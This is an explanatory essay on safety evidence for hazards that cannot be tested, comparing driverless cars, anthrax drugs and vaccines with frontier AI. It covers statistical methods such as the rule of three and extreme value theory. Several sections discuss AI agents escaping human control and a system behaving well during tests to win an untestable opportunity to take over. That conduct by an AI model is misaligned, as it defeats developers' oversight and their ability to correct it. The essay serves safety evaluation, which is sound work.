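# Safety evidence for hazardous situations that cannot be deliberately tested

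## Hazards that cannot be produced for a test

Before a product goes into use, its makers usually test it in the conditions where it might do harm. Car companies, for example, crash cars into barriers, which shows fairly well what a collision would do to the people inside. Some hazards cannot be tested this way. The dangerous conditions may be too rare to wait for or impossible to create without injuring someone, or the harm may be so large and permanent that a failed test would itself be a disaster. Developers and regulators must then judge whether the system is safe in those conditions from indirect evidence, such as long records of uneventful use, simulations, animal experiments, artificial scenarios and reasoning about how the system works. Automated driving and medicine have relied on such evidence for years, and the evaluation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models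 at a given time) now does too.

### A child, a drug and an AI agent

A company cannot send a real child into the road to find out in advance how its driverless car will respond. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days later. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby and no safety operator in the car. By Waymo's account, as reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport, according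 to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The second case is raxibacumab, a drug for inhalational anthrax, the disease caused by breathing in spores of the bacterium *Bacillus anthracis*. *Efficacy of ANTHRASIL (Anthrax Immune Globulin Intravenous (Human))* counts 21 reported US cases from 1900 to 2001 and gives a mortality rate above 86% without treatment. In 2001, eleven people developed the disease after letters carrying spores went through the US mail, and five of them died despite intensive care and several antibiotics. According to *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*, antibiotics reduce the bacteria in the blood but have no direct effect on the toxins, which cause most of the illness and death. Raxibacumab is an antibody against a component of the toxin. A trial of whether it saves human lives would need patients with inhalational anthrax, which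 very few people catch.

The third case, which has no precedent, is an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out actions over many steps) in a position to cause a catastrophe, for example by permanently escaping human control. Its developers want to know whether it would do so. In the essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky writes that when an AI has a real opportunity to take control, "we can't exactly run a clean test of the situation." Karnofsky contrasts this with car safety, where faults tend to show up on quiet roads before they matter on busy ones.

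### Rarity, harm and irreversibility

A large enough fleet will eventually encounter children running into the road, but the obstacle is how long that takes. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by Phil Koopman, compares the problem to Powerball, a US lottery. Someone who recorded the payouts on a million tickets would very probably see no grand prize, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million, and would learn nothing from the data about the outcome that matters most. Koopman calls a severe crash an inverse lottery win. He roughly estimates that the chance of dying in a car crash for each mile driven is the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets, or about one death per 100 million miles.

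The probability distribution of driving events has a heavy tail, meaning that its extreme end, where the worst cases lie, holds an enormous number of different rare events. Each is too unlikely to appear in the collected data, but together they pose a risk too large to ignore. Engineers could manage a single rare event if they could name it and prepare for it, but they cannot do that for so many. Many of these events combine familiar things. Koopman describes a person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and a construction worker holding a portable stop sign on a pole. The car should stop for the pedestrian, wait and then drive on, but it should stay stopped for the worker until the worker turns the sign. A car might have met thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs and still get the combination wrong. The Santa Monica crash also combined familiar things, since double-parked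 cars and running children are both common outside a school.

Anthrax treatments are hard to test in people because natural cases are rare and deliberately infecting volunteers might kill many of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states in *Animal Rule Information* that deliberately exposing people to agents such as anthrax would be unethical and that efficacy studies after an accidental or hostile release have not been feasible. It approved raxibacumab on 14 December 2012 under a rule that accepts animal studies as evidence of efficacy in such cases. *Estimation of Time Period for Effective Human Inhalational Anthrax Treatment* notes that there have been too few natural cases, especially since antitoxins became available, to derive treatment guidelines, and that animal models "have had to suffice". The same ethical obstacle applies to driving tests, in which engineers can push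 a dummy in front of a car as a substitute for a person.

Another obstacle is that some failures could not be corrected. After a crash or a patient's death, people can still find the cause and change the design. Karnofsky describes the worst case in car-safety research as a handful of accidents followed by a recall. If an AI system permanently took control from humans, nobody could recall it. In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that developers could not watch this happen and then go, "Oops, rewind, retrain."

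The distinction affects what can be learned later. A bigger fleet gathers rare road events faster, and doctors may one day learn from an accident or an attack how a drug performs in people whom no trial could have exposed. Neither way of learning is available for a catastrophe that would make correction impossible. An AI agent may also meet the other two obstacles, since real opportunities of this kind have no track record and creating such an opportunity would put people at risk.

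### The premise between test and target

The target situation is the hazardous situation that someone wants evidence about but nobody can produce for a test. The test situation is the one in which investigators observe the system. External validity is the degree to which a result from the test situation also holds in the target situation. A proxy is something observable that investigators study in place of the target situation or outcome, such as a dummy for a child, a rabbit for a patient, or a harmless task for a dangerous one.

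Any argument from a proxy has the same form:

1. The system behaved safely in the test situation.
2. If it behaves safely in the test situation, it will behave safely in the target situation.
3. Therefore it will behave safely in the target situation.

Testing supplies line 1, and more tests of the same kind make line 1 more certain but not line 2. For the car, line 2 requires that its sensors and software respond to a dummy as they would to a child. For the anthrax drug, it requires that the disease harm the animal in much the same way it harms a person, and that the drug interrupt the disease in much the same way in both. For the AI agent, it requires that the agent's behaviour stay the same once the opportunity is real.

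Investigators ordinarily check such a premise by taking readings in the target situation and comparing them with the test results. Karnofsky's example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. The company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the laboratory readings did not carry over to the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out partly through independent tests under road conditions. Investigators cannot take the equivalent readings for an untestable hazard.

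Investigators can still gather indirect support by showing that results from one test situation correctly predicted behaviour in another, somewhat closer to the target, and arguing that the pattern will continue. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the AI version, in which developers train a system on one set of situations, A, see that it also behaves well on a second set, B, and infer that it will behave well on a third set, C, which they cannot safely test. This argument is reasonable and better than having A alone, but it assumes that the step from B to C resembles the step from A to B, which is another linking premise that nobody can check directly. Its strength depends on what changes at the last step. For a drug that has worked in two species, the change is to one more species, whereas an AI system that has behaved well in two sets of harmless situations must behave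 well where misbehaviour could succeed for the first time. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters by their conduct while he still held power over them.

Engineers in several safety-critical industries bring such reasoning together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice is new in AI. *Safety Cases* (2024) observed that researchers had called on developers to show that their systems were safe but had not specified what the evidence should look like. One advantage of a safety case is that line 2 must be written down, so a critic can ask what supports it.

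### Generalization without room for mistakes

Carlsmith calls the AI version of this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He uses "input" to mean everything about an AI system's situation, including the text it receives, its surroundings, its history and the actions open to it. An input is dangerous if it gives the system an option with a non-trivial chance of causing a catastrophic loss of human control, and safe otherwise. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, but they must use that work to ensure the system behaves well on dangerous ones. If they get this wrong, they cannot learn from the failure and try again.

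In the Austin talk, Carlsmith described two kinds of safe inputs. Developers can study a weaker system that could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, or the full-strength system while it has no dangerous options, for instance inside a closed test environment. Carlsmith prefers that developers raise a system's capabilities while its options are closed off, test it thoroughly, and only then give it dangerous options. Otherwise they face an unfamiliar system and an untested situation at the same time.

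It can be hard to tell from an input alone whether it is safe or dangerous. Two requests may look identical, but if human overseers can monitor only one closely enough to block a harmful action, the other is dangerous. The move from safe to dangerous inputs must also be made again for each new system and each new set of dangerous inputs. Carlsmith counts a successful first move as meaningful evidence that the method works, but cautions that a system with bad aims might pass up one opportunity because it expects a better one later.

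It may still be possible to judge whether a system will be safe in a situation that cannot be tested. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend, Bob, would not kill him given the chance, although this has never been tested. He bases this on Bob's past behaviour, general knowledge of human behaviour, and perhaps a little introspection. Bob also wants to avoid prison. The first crewed moon landing succeeded because engineers had built enough analogues and run enough earlier tests. An AI system also needs to be safe only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, rather than on every one imaginable. Carlsmith repeats this point in a follow-up essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*

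The example of Bob shows that people can reasonably trust an agent in a situation they have never tested. But much of its force comes from evidence about other people. Countless people have had the opportunity to kill a friend, and very few have taken it, so the behavior of people like Bob in that situation is well documented. There is no comparable record for AI systems with a real chance of taking control. Carlsmith does not extend the comparison that far either, and thinks that humans should not have the option to take over the world.

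Five further difficulties make the inference harder for advanced AI:

- Evaluators may be unable to tell whether behaviour is good even on safe inputs, for example when a system takes a great many complicated actions in a field they do not understand.
- Developers may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away, as they have with jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.
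- Some useful safe inputs are out of reach, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer, and the supply shrinks as systems grow more capable and find dangerous options in more places.
- The system may itself work against the safety effort, for instance by behaving well in tests in order to win the opportunity that the tests are there to guard.
- The internal processes of current models are largely opaque, so developers cannot simply look inside to see how a model will respond to something new.

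Carlsmith considers the fourth probably the most worrying, and it has little counterpart in the other two cases. A nuclear plant does not try to be unsafe, and viruses spread without understanding the laboratory that contains them. If an AI system knew which situations its developers could test and was trying to reach one they could not test, its good conduct on A and B would be weaker evidence about C than the same conduct from an ordinary machine-learning system.

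Whether systems will develop such aims is an open question. Carlsmith concedes that the worry would look oddly specific if it rested only on the fact that training can generalise imperfectly, since a model trained to be agreeable might go wrong in countless ways that have nothing to do with seizing power. The specific worry about power rests on a separate argument, known as instrumental convergence, that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. Carlsmith adds that a system that has learned to cheat on its tasks will not necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance. Carlsmith proposes combining intensive study of behaviour with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

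The main kinds of substitute evidence differ in what investigators observe, and each needs its own version of line 2.

| Kind of evidence | What investigators observe | Premise that links it to the target situation |
|---|---|---|
| Record without failures | Past use in which the harm did not occur | Future use resembles past use, and the record is long enough for the hazard to have shown itself |
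| Statistical extrapolation | Near misses, or common and mild events | The pattern in the observed range continues into the tail |
| Simulation and staging | A computer model, a dummy or a rehearsed emergency | The imitation reproduces every feature on which the system's response depends |
| Animals and indirect medical measures | Survival in another species, or a laboratory reading in patients | The harm and the treatment work in the same way in the people at risk, and the reading tracks the outcome that matters |
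| Harmless stand-in tasks | An AI model's performance on a safe task that resembles a dangerous one | Success or failure on the safe task predicts ability on the dangerous one |
| Constructed scenarios | An AI model's conduct in an artificial situation that offers an opportunity or a motive to misbehave | The model would act the same way if the situation were real |
| Replays of real use | A new model's responses to situations taken from earlier use | Earlier use contains situations like the target, and the model responds to the replay as it would to the original |
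| Arguments from mechanism | The internal workings that produce the behaviour | The account of those workings is correct and still holds under conditions that nobody has observed |

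## What a long record without failures can show

The simplest evidence about a rare hazard is a long period of use in which the harm has not happened. The level of safety this record can support depends first on its length, and statisticians can estimate it quickly with the rule of three.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. A trial might be a mile of driving, an hour of flight or one vaccinated infant. The chance of getting through all n without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and by convention statisticians draw the line where its chance falls to 5%:

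(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. This gives a bound of 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The bound means that if the true failure probability were above 3/n, a record of this length without failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the system is that safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before anyone tested it.

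### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as a trial and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

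Even that figure is optimistic. A car as safe as a human driver would be involved in about three deaths on average over that distance, so it would pass the test only one time in twenty. A car ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. When Kalra and Paddock allow for deaths during the test, they find that testers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate.

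All these figures assume that the car stays the same and is used in the same way, on the same mix of roads and in the same weather. Software updates change the car, and expansion to a new city changes the conditions in which it is used. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but considers the calculation useful anyway. If a record is too short to support a claim when nothing changes, it is certainly too short when the car or its use changes.

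### Ultra-reliable software

Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft more than twenty years earlier. A common target for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation is at most one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years with a thousand copies of the system running around the clock.

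In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that redundancy would not solve this problem. A popular form of redundancy was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by vote. Three programs of modest reliability could make one extremely reliable system this way, but only if they failed independently, and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how rarely the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of a single ultra-reliable program.

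Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a second argument the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates it as evidence arrives. An assessor who starts with no useful opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failing. A year without failure therefore supports only even odds of a second such year, which is far from showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Strigini recalls that the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence, and that the other evidence was too weak to justify that confidence.

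### Letting earlier evidence count

Before developers deploy a driverless car, they review the design, run simulations and drive it with a safety operator on board. A Bayesian assessor can take all of this into account, but the answer then depends on the prior, and engineers can rarely defend a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. The assessor states only the partial beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the most pessimistic result (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*).

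Take a developer who is 90% confident, before any driverless operation, that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and who will claim nothing about the remaining 10%. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at a tenth of the human rate and the 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the driving record has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a safer car is likelier to produce it, and the required distance is

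n = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.109 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 76 million miles

This is a little over a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But if the developer starts with 50% confidence instead of 90%, the same formula gives 300 million miles, slightly more than the test that ignores prior evidence. The reduction comes entirely from the earlier evidence, and someone still has to show that 90% was reasonable. Strigini, who helped apply the method to driverless cars, also stresses that the final confidence depends heavily on the confidence an assessor can justify beforehand.

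In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Peter Popov (2026) calls it implausible to give a car the same accident rate for every mile, since the risk on a sunny day differs from the risk in heavy rain. He prefers to estimate a separate rate for each set of conditions, along with the share of driving that takes place in each.

This can raise the overall estimated accident rate even after driving without an accident, as Popov illustrates with made-up figures for five sets of conditions. The assessor expects a tenth of the driving to be in the most dangerous conditions. The fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, a quarter of them in those conditions. The estimated accident rate falls in all five sets of conditions, but the overall estimate, worked out from Popov's figures, rises from about 2.3 to about 2.5 accidents per thousand miles because the fleet does more of its driving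 than expected where the risk is greatest. An assessor who counted only total miles and accidents would miss this. Popov also finds conservative Bayesian inference brittle, since adding two accidents to the same 500 miles made its predictions too pessimistic to be useful.

### Waymo's road record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the paper's first calculation. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

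| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large, but some narrower comparisons remain unsettled. For example, Waymo cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where 13 were expected, and that difference is not statistically significant.

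The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has checked part of this independently. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with the US government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own injury figure. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. The study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do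 not have to disclose.

Most of the criticism concerns the human crash rates used for comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) derives these rates from police crash records and traffic estimates. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to the company.

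A more serious concern is where the cars drive. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes the University of Michigan engineer Henry Liu, who points out that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is reasonable for city streets but does not support a claim about driving in general. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

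Empty cars also complicate the count, because nobody inside them can be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This could make the injury figures look better than they should, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. In an insurance study of 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in recent models, which partly answers this objection.

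Software updates are harder to deal with. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a new version might be worse. Waymo pools the miles from all versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The time needed to rebuild the record after a reset depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was covering roughly 4 million miles a week that spring. By the rule of three, a new version would need about 14 million miles, less than a month's driving, without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human rate. To show the same for deaths, it would need well over a year without one, and Waymo would almost certainly change the software again before then.

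The record still cannot show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely have reached the 95% threshold. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had already been involved in two fatal crashes, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider.

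With so few deaths, the result depends on how they are counted. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by two deaths and got about 64 million miles per death, worse than the American average of about 80 million. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects that this counts a whole death against Waymo for each crash that involved several vehicles, while the national figure spreads each death over the miles of all the vehicles involved. Koopman divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which leaves Waymo with 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. His method is closer to how the national figure is calculated, but one more crash could change the result substantially. He has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

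The Argument concludes that cars with far fewer serious crashes will very probably have fewer fatal ones. This is a reasonable prediction, and city officials often act on weaker evidence. But it extrapolates from common crashes to rare ones, and the mileage alone does not establish it.

### The RotaShield vaccine

Medicine faces the same problem when a drug has a rare side effect. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. One of about 4,600 infants on placebo also developed it. The condition occurs naturally in infants, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

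Doctors then vaccinated hundreds of thousands of infants. By July 1999 they had reported 15 cases of intussusception after vaccination, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Trudy Murphy and colleagues at the CDC estimated in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (2001) that the vaccine caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants who received it. Later estimates were close to one in 10,000. At that rate, a trial that vaccinates 10,000 infants would have one extra case on average, and a 37% chance of having none.

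Regulators therefore wanted much larger trials of the next rotavirus vaccines. The manufacturer of one of them, RotaTeq, enrolled about 70,000 infants and gave half of them the vaccine. In the six weeks after any dose, six vaccinated infants and five on placebo developed intussusception. This was good evidence that RotaTeq did not carry RotaShield's level of risk, and the FDA approved it in 2006.

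The RotaTeq trial could not rule out a small risk of intussusception, a type of bowel blockage. After millions of doses, monitoring showed that the newer rotavirus vaccines also cause some cases. The CDC estimates the risk at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 US infants, which it considers far smaller than the benefit. At a rate of one in 50,000, the trial would have contained less than one extra case on average. The trial also gave the first dose only to infants between 6 and 12 weeks old, so it could not show what would happen if doctors started vaccinating older infants.

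### Opportunities that never arose

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the risk only under the conditions that the trials included. Enrolling more infants aged 6 to 12 weeks would therefore not have bounded the risk for infants aged six months.

This problem is often manageable in city driving. Waymo reports that its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who step out suddenly from behind parked vehicles, as the child in Santa Monica did, so the pedestrian figures include cases close to the target situation.

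The chance that a conversation with an AI system ends in a catastrophic action is the chance that the conversation offers a real opportunity for one, multiplied by the chance that the model takes it. Suppose a model has held a billion conversations without a catastrophe. The rule of three limits the combined probability to about three in a billion per conversation. But if only 20 of those conversations offered a real opportunity, the record shows only that the model takes such opportunities less than about 14% of the time. If none did, the record puts no limit on how likely the model is to take one, and another billion conversations without an opportunity would not change that.

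Developers could also greatly increase the combined risk without changing the model. If they gave it control of important computer systems, opportunities that had never come up might become routine. Popov's fleet similarly became riskier by driving more often in dangerous conditions, but the assessor had at least some evidence about how the cars behaved in those conditions.

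## Extrapolating from near misses and low probabilities

A driving record without crashes may still contain many near misses. If near misses become rarer in a regular way as they become more severe, researchers can extend the pattern to estimate how often a crash would happen. Civil engineers were the first to use this method, for example to estimate how often the sea will rise above a wall of a given height. Traffic researchers now apply it to crashes, and AI researchers have begun to apply it to rare behaviour in language models.

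### Measuring how close a crash came

The method needs a number for how close each event came to a crash. One such number is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If one car clears the middle of a junction and another reaches it one second later, the post-encroachment time is one second.

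Åsljung's doctoral thesis, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2022), also uses the brake threat number. This is the braking a car needs to avoid a collision, divided by the hardest braking it can manage. The car in the first example must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to avoid the one in front. If it can manage 8, its brake threat number is about 0.3. If the number is above 1, braking can no longer prevent the crash.

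### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions. It shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the values above a high enough threshold follow approximately the same family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution. A researcher chooses a threshold u, keeps only the observations above it (the exceedances) and fits the curve to them. The chance that an exceedance goes beyond some higher value x is then

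P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far exceedances typically go beyond the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly the tail declines. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), which is exponential. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a maximum value.

In an invented example, a test fleet drives 100,000 km and records 200 near misses with a brake threat number above 0.5. The fitted curve has σ = 0.05 and ξ = 0. A crash becomes unavoidable at 1, so the chance that a near miss reaches that value is exp(−0.5/0.05), or about 0.000045. Multiplying by 200 gives 0.009 crashes per 100,000 km, or one crash per 11 million km. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive about 33 million km without a crash to support the same rate.

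The saving is large, but the answer depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss above 0.5 reaches 1 | Estimated crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | No crashes |
| 0 | 0.0045% | One per 11 million km |
| 0.1 | 0.098% | One per 510,000 km |

With 200 exceedances, the typical sampling error in ξ is about 0.07, so an analyst could not reliably distinguish these three cases using the fleet's data. Lowering the threshold would add data, but it would also include ordinary driving that may not follow the curve. Raising it would leave fewer near misses and increase the sampling error. Åsljung notes that finding a suitable threshold is difficult in practice and often relies on experience.

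### Comparisons with real crashes

Researchers can check these estimates in places where crashes have happened. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, studied right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic lights. According to *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, they measured post-encroachment times from eight-hour recordings of traffic. At seven of the junctions, the estimated number of crashes fell within the statistical range that the crash history supported, and Songchitruksa and Tarko called the relationship promising. That is a notable result from a few hours of near misses, but the estimates fell outside the range at the other five junctions, so a regulator could not rely on them alone.

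Later researchers applied the method to other manoeuvres. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* used post-encroachment times from 4,189 lane changes. In *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, Farah and Azevedo (2017) used time to collision to estimate head-on crashes during overtaking.

In the Chalmers work, Åsljung and colleagues compared two types of near-miss measure on data from human drivers and got clearly different crash estimates. The credible estimates came from measuring how close a driver came to the point where a crash was unavoidable, as the brake threat number does. The other type, such as time to collision, measures closeness to the impact itself. A likely reason it did worse is that a car too close to stop usually crashes, so few near misses have a time to collision of a fraction of a second, and the tail of the distribution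 does not run smoothly down to zero.

The team then tested the better measure on 250,000 km of driving and compared the result with crash statistics. The estimates were again credible, but two ways of fitting the curve led to different conclusions. When the team used only the few most extreme events, the drivers appeared much safer than average. Åsljung's explanation is that they were trained test drivers. That may be right, but the comparison cannot show which fit was better if nobody knows how safe the drivers were.

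The thesis covers only collisions with other vehicles, so its estimates don't include the risk of hitting a child who runs into the road. Its measures also don't account for how severe a crash would be. Åsljung checked the method on human driving because no complete automated system was available.

Near misses may be most useful for catching a bad software update early. In a simulation, a monitor that extrapolated from near misses stopped unsafe software much sooner than one that relied on crashes. The monitor can also be too cautious. In the simulated scenarios, a measure based on each car's predicted motion registered four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from the cars' actual motion.

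### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a harmful request a thousand times and then comply once. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model responds to it with a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% is comparable to a near miss, because a single test would almost certainly look safe.

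Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the worst query a model will meet after release. The developer tests m queries and expects a much larger number, n. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, has no upper limit as p approaches 1, and keeps very small probabilities on a manageable scale.
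3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line through the logarithms of these fractions: log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should exceed, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In extreme value theory, using the straight line means assuming that the tail of the scores has a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this, but their main evidence is that the line often fits.

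In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.2. The threshold therefore rises by 0.3 each time scores above it become ten times rarer.

| Queries | Score that one query exceeds | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.2 | 0.012% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.9 | 0.12% | Forecast |
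| 100,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on four Anthropic models, using another model to write requests for harmful information. From between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The straight-line forecast was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. When they instead fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, not only the highest scores, the average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

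If the average error and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were therefore fairly good, but a minority were badly wrong, and a developer would not know in advance which kind they had. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Many queries can also add up to a substantial risk even when each one carries very little. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. For this combined risk, the average error with 1,000 test queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

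In another experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking or self-preserving. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. A model's choice between two written answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

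The low rate of underestimates is less reassuring than it looks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a line through the top ten scores, plotted in the usual way, forecasts too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. This bias is a by-product of the calculation, not a dependable safety margin. The forecast can still be far too low if the tail bends or the test lacks a dangerous kind of query.

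### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small probability takes many samples. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick but leaves out every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller check, they sampled many answers to each query and still got accurate forecasts.

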